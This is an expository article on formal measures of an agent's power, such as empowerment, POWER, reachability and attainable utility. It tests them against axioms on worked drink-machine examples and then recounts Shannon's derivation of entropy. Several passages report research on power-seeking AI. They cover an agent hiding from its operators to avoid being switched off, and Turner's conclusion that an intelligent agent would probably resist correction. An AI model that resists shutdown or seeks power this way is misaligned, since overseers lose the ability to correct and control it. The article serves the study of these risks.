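# Whether the conditions proposed for a formal measure of power can hold together

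## Measures of power and what it means to set conditions on them

A measure of power is a formula that turns a description of an agent's situation into a number, which is higher where the agent could bring about more. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, because the formulas use only a list of what it can do and what would result. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from philosophers' dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Most other formulas rest on some version of that idea. Researchers have proposed several formulas since 2005, and these sometimes rank the same situations differently.

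Researchers have also proposed conditions that a good formula should meet, and five of them matter here. More options should never mean less power. Unreliable options should count for less. The result should not depend on the agent's own goal or on how someone chooses to describe the world. The ranking of two situations should not flip when the time horizon changes. Each condition sounds harmless, but determining whether one formula can satisfy all five takes a proof, which requires exact definitions.

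### Choice tables and feasible sets

The simplest setting for comparing the measures is a choice table, which lists the probability of each outcome for each action the agent can take. For example, a drinks machine might have three buttons and three possible outcomes.

| | tea | coffee | soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea button | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee button | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| spare button | 0 | 1 | 0 |

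Every row adds up to 1. This machine, the plain machine, is deterministic because each button always leads to the same outcome. A soup machine differs only in the row for its spare button, which yields coffee half the time and soup half the time, so that row is 0, 1/2, 1/2.

Most questions about power can be answered without the full list of buttons. An agent who may toss a coin before pressing can produce any mixture of the rows, and its feasible set is the set of all probability distributions it can bring about this way. On the plain machine, the feasible set contains every split between tea and coffee, with soup at 0. It is a line segment from "tea for sure" to "coffee for sure", and the spare button adds nothing to it. On the soup machine, the feasible set is a triangle that contains this whole segment and has the even chance of coffee or soup as its third corner.

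Most situations involve more than one press of a button. The standard model for them is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the transition probabilities (for each state and action, the probability of each next state), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Future rewards are multiplied by the discount factor once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward due in two steps counts for 0.81 of its full value. Textbook versions add a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and so gives the agent something to maximise. Turner and colleagues leave it out and call the process "rewardless", because they want to know what the agent could do under many different rewards. A choice table is a process with a single move. The agent begins in a start state, presses a button, and then stays for ever in the state "tea",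 "coffee" or "soup".

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. Turner and colleagues describe the future that a policy leads to by its visit distribution. This gives each state a number, found by multiplying the probability of being there at each time step by γ once for each step that has passed, then adding up the results. If γ = 0.9 and the agent presses the tea button, the start state gets 1 and the tea state gets 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The total is 10, or 1/(1 − γ), and is the same under every policy.

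In the longer-lasting case, the feasible set contains the visit distribution of every policy open to the agent. A policy's discounted total reward is each state's reward times its visit figure, summed over states. Two situations with the same feasible set therefore offer the same best total under every reward function. Turner and colleagues list only the policies that never randomise. Mixtures would add points in between, but because the total is a weighted sum, a mixture can never have a higher total than the best of the policies it mixes.

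### Four formulas

**Empowerment.** Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. The purpose, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains it, was to give an artificial agent a motivation of its own that could lead on to more complex behaviour. The formula comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Treat the agent's action as a signal sent into the world and the later state as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel in bits:

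$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action and the next state, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions, with the transition probabilities fixed.

On the plain machine, the best distribution over buttons puts half the probability on tea and half on the two coffee buttons combined. The outcome then has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the button removes all of it. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for two reachable outcomes. By the same reasoning, empowerment in any deterministic table is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct reachable outcomes. On the soup machine, the best distribution puts 4/9 on tea, 1/3 on coffee and 2/9 on the spare button, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 2.25, or about 1.17 bits.

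This spread is used only to calculate the number. As the survey *Empowerment* (2013) points out, even an agent that seeks out empowering states does not choose its actions from it. For longer horizons, a sequence of n actions replaces the single action, and the agent's sensor readings n steps later replace the next state. The user of the formula decides what counts as a sensor. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor selects the components of the state that the agent seeks to control.

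**POWER.** Turner and colleagues write their measure in capitals, which keeps it apart from the everyday word. They begin with the optimal value V*, the largest discounted total that any policy can collect from state s under a reward function R, and average it over a probability distribution D of reward functions. They found two faults in this average. It includes the reward of the starting state, which the agent collects merely for being there and over which it has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the visit figures add up to 1/(1 − γ). So they subtract the starting reward and rescale the rest:

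$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

When each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the plain machine has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. At γ = 0.9, for example, the best total is the start state's reward plus 9 times the larger of the tea and coffee rewards. Subtracting the start state's reward and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 leaves the larger of those two rewards, which averages 2/3. In general, an agent that can reach any of k outcomes with certainty has a POWER of k/(k + 1), so an agent with only one outcome has 1/2. The soup machine has 67/96, about 0.70. POWER is defined relative to the distribution D of reward functions, so if D puts all its weight on a function that rewards only soup, the plain machine has a POWER of 0.

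**Reachability.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a way to stop a learning agent from doing needless damage on the way to its goal, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor that may equal 1. At γᵣ = 1 the formula reduces to the highest probability of ever getting there. On the plain machine tea and coffee then score 1 and soup scores 0, so the reachabilities sum to 2. On the soup machine soup scores 1/2 and the sum is 2.5. With γᵣ = 0.9 every figure shrinks by a tenth, since each drink is one step away.

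Krakovna and colleagues penalize the agent for reducing these figures rather than using them to score its power. The penalty is the average loss in reachability over all states, compared with a baseline in which the agent did nothing. If the agent jams the coffee nozzle of the plain machine, the reachability of coffee falls from 1 to 0, and the average loss over the three drinks is 1/3.

**Attainable utility.** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a finite list of auxiliary reward functions and ask how well the agent could do at each. The attainable utility of a reward function R at state s is the optimal value again:

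$$V_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the list has three entries. The first gives a reward of 1 for tea only, the second gives 1 for soup only, and the third gives 0.2 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 1 for soup. If we count the outcome once, without discounting, the plain machine's attainable utilities are 1, 0 and 0.6. The soup machine's are 1, 0.5 and 0.8. The third value is 0.8 because the spare button now gives that reward on average under the third entry.

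The penalty in *Conservative Agency* adds up the absolute changes in these values, compared with doing nothing. Jamming the coffee nozzle lowers the mixed entry from 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the penalty is 0.4 before scaling. Increases count as well as decreases because an agent that hides from its operators to avoid being switched off becomes better able to collect most rewards, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In small simulated grid worlds, using a list of five randomly generated rewards was enough to keep the agent from most kinds of damage. Both papers note that reachability is a special case of attainable utility. If each state has its own reward function, worth 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot return to a state it has left, the attainable utilities are the reachabilities.

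| Measure | Plain machine | Soup machine |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1.17 bits |
| POWER (uniform rewards) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Reachability of tea, coffee, soup | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Attainable utility, three listed rewards | 1, 0, 0.6 | 1, 0.5, 0.8 |

The rows use different units, so we can compare only how each measure ranks the two machines, not the sizes of the numbers. All four measures rank the soup machine higher.

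### Axioms, uniqueness and impossibility

An axiom on a measure is a condition that must hold in every situation the measure covers, such as that renaming the buttons doesn't change the score. One table in which renaming a button changes the score shows that a measure violates this axiom. Showing that a measure satisfies it takes an argument from the formula, however many tables agree with it. Each axiom is a proposal about how the word "power" should be used, and a reader may reject it.

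A toy case shows what can follow from a list of them. Suppose a measure has to score only menus, that is, choices among some number k of sure outcomes. Impose two rules:

- Zero rule: a menu with one item scores 0.
- Step rule: each further item adds exactly 1.

A menu of two must then score 1, a menu of three must score 2, and so on, so k − 1 is the only formula that meets both conditions. This is a small example of a uniqueness theorem, which proves that exactly one formula, or one family of formulas, meets every condition on a list.

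Under a third rule, the sum rule, two unrelated choices together score the sum of their separate scores. A menu of tea or coffee scores 1, and so does a menu of apple or pear, so together they should score 2. But the pair amounts to a single menu of four combinations (tea with apple, tea with pear, coffee with apple, coffee with pear), which scores 3 under the zero and step rules. This proves that no formula obeys all three rules, a kind of result called an impossibility theorem.

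The conflict can be removed by requiring only that the second item add exactly 1 and that each later item add some positive amount. The base-2 logarithm of k, the number of items, then satisfies all the conditions and gives a menu of four items the value 2. It is also the number of bits that empowerment assigns to a deterministic table.

Anyone who accepts the conditions of a uniqueness theorem must also accept the formula it singles out, and anyone who finds that formula absurd must reject at least one of the conditions. The theorem does not establish that the conditions capture what anyone means by power. An impossibility theorem shows that no formula satisfies all its conditions, so readers must decide which condition to drop or weaken, for reasons the proof does not supply. The two kinds of theorem are closely related, because once a list of conditions has singled out one formula, any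 further condition either already holds for that formula or makes the whole list impossible to satisfy.

Uniqueness theorems about power are most common in the study of voting, where people still prove new ones. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) shows that only one measure of a voter's power satisfies a set of five axioms in systems where voters can delegate their votes to others. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) shows that four axioms determine the measure of concentration of power up to a constant factor.

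In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove that, for an agent facing a world, seven axioms determine their measure of an individual's power except for its unit and one exponent, which must be above 1. The measure is a logarithm of a sum over possible goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had picked the logarithm by hand and called that choice "somewhat arbitrary". In the 2026 paper, an axiom much like the sum rule above requires the logarithm.

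In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that if a score ignores which outcome belongs to which goal, a high value cannot guarantee that people get what they want. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee and presses a button on a machine that delivers the drink they want nine times in ten and otherwise delivers nothing. Someone then swaps the wires, and the person, unaware of it, goes on pressing the same buttons. The outcome carries 0.9 bits about the person's goal both before and after the swap, so an observer can infer the goal equally well. But the person's chance of getting the drink they want has dropped from 0.9 to 0. A score that ignores which drink belongs to which goal must rate the two machines alike. The proof holds the person's behaviour fixed. Someone who noticed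 the swap and pressed the other button would again have a 0.9 chance, and formulas that take the best available policy, as POWER and reachability do, assume that the agent knows the wiring.

### What depends on the formula

AI researchers have two uses for a measure of power, and in both a great deal turns on which formula is meant.

Turner and colleagues formalise the claim that capable agents will tend to seek power whatever their goals. In their definition, an action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, and a distribution that rewards only staying in a dead end gives the dead end the highest POWER. They therefore take any distribution and compare states under every possible reassignment of its rewards among the states. If one state's feasible set contains a relabelled copy of another's, the state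 with the larger set has the higher POWER in at least as many reassignments as it has the lower. Such models usually represent being switched off as a state with no way out, so policies that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that a highly intelligent agent would very probably resist correction.

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and according to the paper it does not prove that a superintelligent system will seek power. The paper also shows that an action leading to more POWER is not always optimal for more goals. In one small environment, the action that leads to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while the action that leads to 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. The theorem does not apply when power is measured as empowerment, so that measure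 would need a new proof.

The other use of these measures is in designing agents. Reachability and attainable utility began as penalties to restrain an agent. Heitzig and Potham go further and propose an AI system whose whole objective is an aggregate of the power of the humans around it, and which does not try to guess what those humans currently want. Earlier proposals of this kind used empowerment. A system that maximises a formula will steer towards the states that score highly under it, so a flaw in the formula will also be a flaw in how the system behaves.

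Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured how much the choice of measure matters in ordinary cases. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, where every state was a choice table with eight actions and five outcomes. They scored each state by its empowerment, by how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from the outcome, and by a figure that rises with the person's chances of attaining each goal. Empowerment and the observer's figure had the same top state in 57.8% of the environments, and the observer's figure and the attainment figure did in 41.8%. The average rank correlation between empowerment and the attainment figure (Kendall's tau) was 0.581, so the two put roughly one pair of states in five in opposite orders. The test was lenient, since every outcome counted as a possible goal and nobody had swapped any wires.

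## Five conditions on a measure of power, each in a weak and a strong form

When two formulas rank the same pair of situations in opposite orders, a condition can show which formula is wrong, but only if the condition is exact enough to test on a table. "Unreliable options should count for less" is too vague for this, because it has at least two readings, and empowerment satisfies one but violates the other. Each of the other four conditions also has a weak reading and one or more stronger ones.

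A test needs one number per situation. Empowerment and POWER each give one, but reachability and attainable utility give a list, so their score below is the sum of the list. Krakovna and colleagues average over states instead, but an average would fall if the modeller added a drink that no machine serves. POWER still uses uniformly distributed rewards, and attainable utility still uses its list of three. A cruder form of reachability, which counts the outcomes that the agent can reach with any positive probability, gets its own verdicts. Every verdict concerns choice tables and one-step empowerment until the last condition, which introduces time.

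Another machine, the lucky-dip machine, has two buttons. One gives tea or coffee at even odds, and the other gives soup or cocoa at even odds. The machine's empowerment is 1 bit, its reachabilities sum to 2, its count is 4 and its POWER is 37/60, or about 0.62.

### Monotonicity

The weak form requires that if the feasible set of situation x contains that of situation y, then x scores at least as high as y. The strict form adds that x scores higher if its set also contains something that y's does not. The intuition is that an agent in x could always behave as if it were in y.

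*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives an equivalent statement: x's feasible set contains y's exactly when the best attainable value at x is at least that at y for every utility function. One direction is immediate, because a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. For the other, suppose y offers some distribution that x does not. The feasible set of x is convex (it contains every mixture of its members), so a flat surface separates it from that distribution. The direction perpendicular to the surface assigns a utility to each outcome, and under those utilities the best attainable value at y is strictly higher than at x.

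The resulting order, called the dominance order, leaves many pairs unranked. If one machine offers tea and coffee and another offers tea and soup, each has an option the other lacks. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. Any monotone map from feasible sets to numbers makes such pairs comparable. Oberman calls these maps scalarizations and lists POWER and empowerment among them. Where the dominance order ranks a pair, a scalarization can't reverse the ranking, though under the weak form it may give both the same score.

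*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power without a number, as a relation between decision trees. One tree confers at least as much power as another if it makes all of the other's lotteries available. The paper shows that an agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not, though not certain, to choose an action that leaves it a strictly larger set of lotteries.

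All the measures pass the weak form. POWER, reachability and attainable utility take the best value for each goal over the feasible set, and that value cannot fall when the set grows. The count of reachable outcomes cannot fall either. Empowerment cannot fall when someone adds a button, because the old distribution over buttons remains available. A button that only mixes the rows of others adds no capacity.

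Only POWER passes the strict form. If the lucky-dip machine gets a third button that gives tea or soup at even odds, the feasible set grows, because no mixture of the old buttons gives those odds. Yet empowerment stays at 1 bit, because four drinks carry at most 2 bits of uncertainty and knowing the button always leaves 1. The best chance of each drink is still 1/2, so the reachabilities still sum to 2, and the count of reachable drinks is still 4. Attainable utility fails on a machine with a tea button and a soup button, where an agent already scores 1 on each of the three listed rewards, so a coffee button adds nothing. POWER passes because a new point outside the old set is the best choice for some reward function and all those close to it, and uniform rewards give those functions a positive probability. POWER would also fail with a distribution that rewards only soup.

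The usual objection is that extra options can hurt the person who has them when other people react to them. For example, a robber has reason to threaten a clerk who can open the safe but not one facing a time lock. The formal condition still holds, because a feasible set takes everyone else's behaviour as given. If the robber behaves differently towards the two clerks, their transition probabilities differ and neither set need contain the other. But this means the condition gives no ranking in exactly the cases that motivated the objection. Oberman, who studies an AI adviser that can act only through a person who follows its advice, deals with the problem by defining the person's power as the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Even there, more influence is guaranteed to leave the adviser at least as powerful only under the extra assumption that it can recommend anything the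 person could have done anyway.

A second difficulty concerns options that the agent can't find. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you choosing the winning lottery ticket, yet you hardly have the power to win the lottery. They construct a state with 10^(10^10) actions, of which one leads to a first end state, one to a second, and all the rest to a third. A neighbouring state has only two end states, but half its actions lead to each. In the long run, POWER is 3/4 for the first state and 2/3 for the second. An agent learning by trial would almost never discover the two rare actions, so they also define a version of POWER that uses the policies the agent would actually find. That version ranks the second state higher until the agent discovers the rare actions. Like Turner and colleagues, Heitzig and Potham deliberately depart from monotonicity. They build human error into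 their measure, so very large menus can lower power.

### Reliability

The noise form concerns what happens after the agent has acted. Let K be any rule that replaces each outcome o by an outcome o′ with probability K(o′|o), whatever the agent did. The new table is

$$p'(o' \mid a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,K(o' \mid o)$$

and the condition says that it never scores higher than the old one. K may add noise, as when a faulty chute sometimes drops the wrong cup, or it may only rename or merge outcomes. Since the agent has no influence over K, K should not be able to add to its control.

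Empowerment passes by the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Summed reachability also passes. The best chance of o′ under the new table is at most the sum over o of K(o′|o) times the best chance of o. Because K's probabilities add up to 1 for each o, summing these bounds over o′ gives the old total, so the new total cannot exceed it.

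The count fails because making the machine worse can raise it. The plain machine reaches two drinks, but if a fault swaps one cup in a hundred for soup, it reaches three. Attainable utility fails because K may turn outcomes into ones that happen to score higher on the list. If someone exchanges every tea for a soup, the plain machine's sum rises from 1.6 to 2.

The failure of POWER is less obvious. Suppose each cup of tea carries a number, odd or even by pure chance, and the modeller lists odd tea and even tea as separate states with separate random rewards. The tea button now yields the average of two independent rewards, which tends to be closer to 1/2 than a single reward is. POWER is then 31/48, or about 0.65. Wiping off the numbers is a form of processing, and it raises POWER to 2/3, the value for the plain machine. Ordinary noise doesn't raise POWER. If a fault replaces a share ε of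 all cups with a drink drawn at random, POWER becomes (1 − ε) times its old value plus ε/2, which can't exceed the old value because POWER under uniform rewards is at least 1/2.

The noise form itself is open to doubt. Imagine that someone can withdraw either of two foreign banknotes, but the shops accept neither. If a machine at the door automatically changes each one into a different local note, the person seems to gain something. Under the noise form this adds no power, because the person can't bring about more things than before. Anyone who thinks it does add power has goals in mind, which aren't part of the noise form.

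The securing form requires that, for any k of at least 2, a table whose k actions lead with certainty to k different outcomes score strictly higher than a table whose k actions all lead to uncertain results. Heitzig and Potham treat a choice between two certain outcomes as more power than a choice between two coin tosses because people plan around what they can count on.

POWER satisfies the securing form. Every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, and the best of several averages never exceeds the average of the bests. With at least two buttons and independent rewards, it is sometimes lower, so lotteries have a strictly lower expected value. The lucky-dip machine, for example, scores 37/60 against the plain machine's 40/60. Empowerment gives both machines 1 bit and summed reachability gives both 2, so both measures fail. The count is higher for the lucky dip, 4 to 2. Attainable utility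 can also be higher for lotteries. If one button gives coffee or soup and another gives tea or soup, each at even odds, the three listed rewards come to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, a sum of 1.8, against 1.6 for sure tea and sure coffee.

Empowerment meets the noise form but fails the securing form, and POWER does the reverse, so neither form is a stronger version of the other. Whether Heitzig and Potham's measure meets the securing form depends on the exponent it places on each goal's chance of success. When each goal is a single outcome and the agent always makes its best choice, an exponent of 1 turns the measure into the logarithm of summed reachability, which fails the securing form. Their reliability axiom rules out an exponent of 1, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow it.

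The securing form is awkward because what counts as a "sure outcome" depends on how finely we describe outcomes. A cup of tea is one outcome if we ignore its temperature, but several if we record its temperature exactly.

### Goal independence

In its weakest form, this condition requires that the score not depend on the goal the agent actually has. Losing interest in travelling does not take away a person's ability to travel. The middle form requires symmetry, meaning that the score must not change when we swap which outcomes the possible goals favour. The strongest form requires the table alone to determine the score, with no distribution over goals as a further input.

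All the measures pass the weakest form as long as the modeller doesn't put the agent's own goal into POWER's distribution or attainable utility's list of rewards. Empowerment, summed reachability and the count also pass the other two forms, since the table is their only input and they use every outcome in the same way. POWER with uniform rewards is symmetric, but it needs its distribution as a further input. Attainable utility needs its list of rewards as a further input, and it isn't symmetric because the list contains a reward for tea alone and none for coffee alone.

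Oberman insists on the strongest form because critics have identified the distribution over rewards as the weak point of theorems about power-seeking. Turner and colleagues instead use a vote over reassigned rewards, which gives each reassignment the same weight although, as they note, some may be more likely than others. The result also holds only for pairs of states, since the reassignments that put state A below state B need not be the ones that put B below C.

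A formula without a distribution probably does not escape the problem. Heitzig and Potham's sum has no weights, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that it equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the chance of an abstract "success" when every listed goal is equally likely. If the list includes twenty variants of one goal and a single version of another, the first goal counts twenty times. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest making every state of the model a goal instead, which moves the choice from the list of goals to the list of states.

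Some also reject the weakest form. How much a particular person has lost seems to depend partly on whether they cared about the options they lost. Oberman's working index of disempowerment therefore uses the person's initial utility function, which deliberately violates the weakest form.

### Representation invariance

An agent's power shouldn't depend on how finely the modeller chooses to describe the world. This idea comes in three grades.

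- Relabelling invariance: renaming actions and outcomes one for one changes nothing.
- Chance-split invariance: suppose an outcome o becomes several outcomes o₁, …, oₘ, and whenever o would have happened, chance selects oⱼ with a fixed probability that does not depend on the action. The score stays the same.
- Choice-split invariance: suppose instead that the agent selects which version of o happens, and that the difference between the versions is irrelevant. The score stays the same.

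Any measure that meets the noise form also has the first two properties. Printing a random number on each teacup is a kind of processing, and so is wiping it off. Neither step can raise the score, so the tables with and without the numbers must score the same. The same argument covers renaming outcomes, because restoring the old names is also processing. Empowerment and summed reachability meet the noise form, so both measures have both properties.

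POWER with uniform rewards and the count also pass relabelling, because they treat all outcomes alike. In the earlier example of the numbered teacups, POWER fails chance-split invariance, and so does the count, which goes from 2 to 3. Attainable utility fails relabelling if the list of rewards stays fixed. When coffee and soup exchange names, the plain machine's scores change from 1, 0 and 0.6 to 1, 1 and 1. If the rewards exchange names too, every measure passes, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

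Suppose the agent can now turn the handle of the teacup to the left or to the right. The plain machine then offers three options: tea-left, tea-right and coffee. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, and summed reachability and the count from 2 to 3, so all four fail choice-split invariance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the error has no upper limit. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface with vast influence over details that matter to none of their possible goals over one that lets them attain every goal they might hold.

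Attainable utility can pass where the others fail. If every reward on the list gives tea-left and tea-right the same value, the best attainable value of each reward is the same whether chance or the agent turns the handle. The list specifies which differences matter, which a table alone doesn't do. For example, a table with a red car and a blue car as outcomes doesn't specify whether the buyer cares about color. Choice-split invariance is therefore hard to defend as a condition on formulas that use only the table, because whether a difference is irrelevant depends on something outside it. Chance-splits raise a milder form of the same worry, because a random number on a cup matters to anyone who has entered a raffle with it.

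Relabelling invariance and weak monotonicity together rank some pairs that the dominance order does not. For example, neither the feasible set of the plain machine nor that of a machine that serves only soup contains the other. But relabelling soup as tea puts the soup machine's feasible set inside the plain machine's, so any measure that meets both conditions gives the plain machine at least as high a score.

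### Horizon robustness

The modeller also chooses how far ahead to look. The strong form of horizon robustness requires that if x scores higher than y at one time horizon or discount factor, it does so at all of them. The weak form requires only that an equal delay preserve the ranking. If x scores higher than y, then a situation where the agent waits d steps with nothing to decide and then arrives in x must score higher than one where it waits the same way and arrives in y. Heitzig and Potham adopt the weak form as an axiom, stating it as the requirement that multiplying all of a person's chances of attaining their goals by the same factor leaves the order of situations unchanged.

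We can test both forms by comparing two machines. The near machine offers tea or coffee at once. The far machine offers all four drinks, but the agent must first take one step through a corridor to reach it.

With a horizon of one step, empowerment is 1 bit for the near machine and 0 for the far one. With two steps, it is 1 bit for the near machine and 2 bits for the far one, so empowerment fails the strong form. It also fails the weak form. At a horizon of two steps, empowerment is higher for the far machine, but moving both machines one step further away reverses the order, because the agent can still choose between tea and coffee at the near machine within the horizon but can't yet choose anything at the far one.

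POWER is 2/3 for the near machine at every discount factor γ, while for the far machine it is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{4\gamma}{5}$$

The far machine has more POWER when γ is above 5/9 and less when it is below. Reachability summed over the four drinks is 2γ for the near machine and 4γ² for the far one, so the ranking reverses at γ = 1/2. Attainable utility with one reward for each drink reverses at the same point. These three measures fail the strong form but pass the weak one, since a delay at a fixed γ multiplies the scores by a common factor and, for POWER, adds a constant. POWER might not pass the weak form if the reward distribution favoured one machine's starting state over the other's. The count passes both forms because it covers everything the agent could ever reach and involves no horizon.

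Whether a large payment from a rich uncle in ten years gives someone more power than a modest salary starting tomorrow seems to depend on whether the question concerns next month or the next thirty years. A measure whose ranking never changed with the time horizon would miss this. On this view, only the weak form is a real requirement, and a reversal in the ranking under the strong form gives information about the situations.

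### The need for non-triviality

A formula that gives every situation a score of 7 is weakly monotone, because the score never falls. Noise never raises the score, the formula uses no goals, and changing the description or horizon has no effect. The formula satisfies every form above except strict monotonicity and the securing form, the only two that require a strict difference between particular tables. The other forms are therefore consistent with one another, but together they don't describe power.

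At least one condition must rule out a measure that gives every situation the same score. A modest one requires that a choice between any two sure outcomes score higher than any single sure outcome. Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out a constant measure by requiring that power rise strictly with each goal's chance of success. Oberman instead sets a zero point, requiring that the adviser's power be exactly zero when its messages have no effect.

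On this test, empowerment gives the plain machine, which offers tea or coffee, 1 bit and a one-button machine 0. POWER gives them 2/3 and 1/2, and both versions of reachability give them 2 and 1. Attainable utility fails, because it gives the plain machine 1.6 and a machine with a single button for soup 2. Two of the three utility functions on the list assign soup a value of 1, so the soup machine scores higher even though its agent can do nothing except receive soup.

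| Condition | Empowerment | POWER, uniform rewards | Reachability, summed | Reachable outcomes, counted | Attainable utility, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, weak | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity, strict | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Reliability, noise form | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Reliability, securing form | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Independent of the actual goal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
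| Symmetric over goals | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No distribution over goals | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Relabelling invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Chance-split invariance | yes | no | yes | no | if the rewards ignore the detail |
| Choice-split invariance | no | no | no | no | if the rewards ignore the detail |
| Same ranking after equal delay | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
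| Same ranking at every horizon | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Two sure outcomes beat one | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

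## How axioms single out Shannon entropy and the Shapley value

None of the five measures in that table passes every row, and testing more formulas one at a time could never show that no formula does. In information theory and the theory of voting, researchers instead wrote down conditions first and then proved which formulas meet them. The proofs are short, and they show what a list of conditions needs to rule out all formulas but one.

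### Shannon's three conditions on uncertainty

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon looked for a measure H(p₁, …, pₙ) of how much "choice" is involved in selecting an event, or how uncertain we are of the outcome, when we know only the probabilities. He required H to have three properties.

- Continuity: H is a continuous function of the probabilities.
- Growth: when n events are equally likely, H increases with n.
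- Grouping: when we break a choice into two successive choices, the original H is the weighted sum of the H of each part.

His example has three events with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We can produce the same probabilities in two steps. A fair coin decides between the first event and the other two, and if it falls on the other two, a further draw picks one of them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Grouping then requires

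$$H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac16\right) = H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\, H\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13\right)$$

The factor 1/2 is there because the further draw takes place only half the time. Shannon proved that only one form meets all three conditions:

$$H = -K \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The positive constant K only sets the unit. With base-2 logarithms and K = 1, the unit is the bit, and both sides of the example equal about 1.46 bits.

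The proof starts with n equally likely events, for which H takes the value A(n). A choice among eight cases is three successive choices between two, so grouping gives A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(sᵐ) = mA(s). Three cases can be compared with two because 3¹² = 531,441 lies between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰. By the growth condition, 12A(3) then lies between 19A(2) and 20A(2), so the ratio A(3)/A(2) is between 1.58 and 1.67. The base-2 logarithm of 3 lies within the same bounds for the same reason. Higher powers of 3 bring the bounds arbitrarily close together, so the ratio must equal log₂ 3. The same argument works for any two numbers, so A(n) = K log n for some constant K.

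Unequal probabilities follow from a lottery. Take six equally likely tickets and give three to the first event, two to the second and one to the third. Drawing a ticket is then the same as first drawing an event and then drawing one of its tickets. In bits, grouping says that

$$\log_2 6 = H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac16\right) + \tfrac12\log_2 3 + \tfrac13 \log_2 2 + \tfrac16\log_2 1$$

so H is 2.58 − 0.79 − 0.33 = 1.46. Any fractions can be turned into tickets in this way, and continuity covers the remaining probabilities.

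Grouping does the most to narrow the choice to Shannon entropy, but other measures satisfy it too. The number of prime factors of n, counting repeats, also turns products into sums, and extending it to fractions yields a measure that obeys grouping wherever the probabilities are fractions. That measure gives eight equally likely cases a score of 3 and seven a score of 1. The growth condition rules it out. Rényi's *On Measures of Entropy and Information* presents a list by the mathematician Faddeev that has no growth condition. It requires that the order of the events not matter, that H be continuous for two events, that a fair coin score 1, and that grouping hold when one event splits into two. Continuity replaces the growth condition, but the proof is harder.

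Shannon gave the theorem little weight. He called it "in no way necessary" for his theory and said that it lent "a certain plausibility" to his definitions, whose real justification lay in their consequences. For example, over a long run of N symbols, a source with entropy H per symbol behaves for most purposes as though it had only 2 to the power HN possible messages, all equally likely. Csiszár (2008) agrees in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* that theorems about what a quantity does are what justify using it as an information measure. Empowerment has a meaning of this kind because it is a channel capacity, which limits how much one can reliably send through the channel. But that meaning concerns messages, and people also want power for other ends, such as getting a drink. A measure of power based on axioms alone would lack the support of theorems about what it does.

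### When additivity replaces grouping

Suppose we roll a die and independently toss a coin. Grouping implies that the uncertainty of the pair is the sum of the two uncertainties, because the coin's uncertainty is the same whatever the die shows. This property is called additivity, and the sum rule for menus is a special case of it. Additivity seems to serve most of the purpose of grouping.

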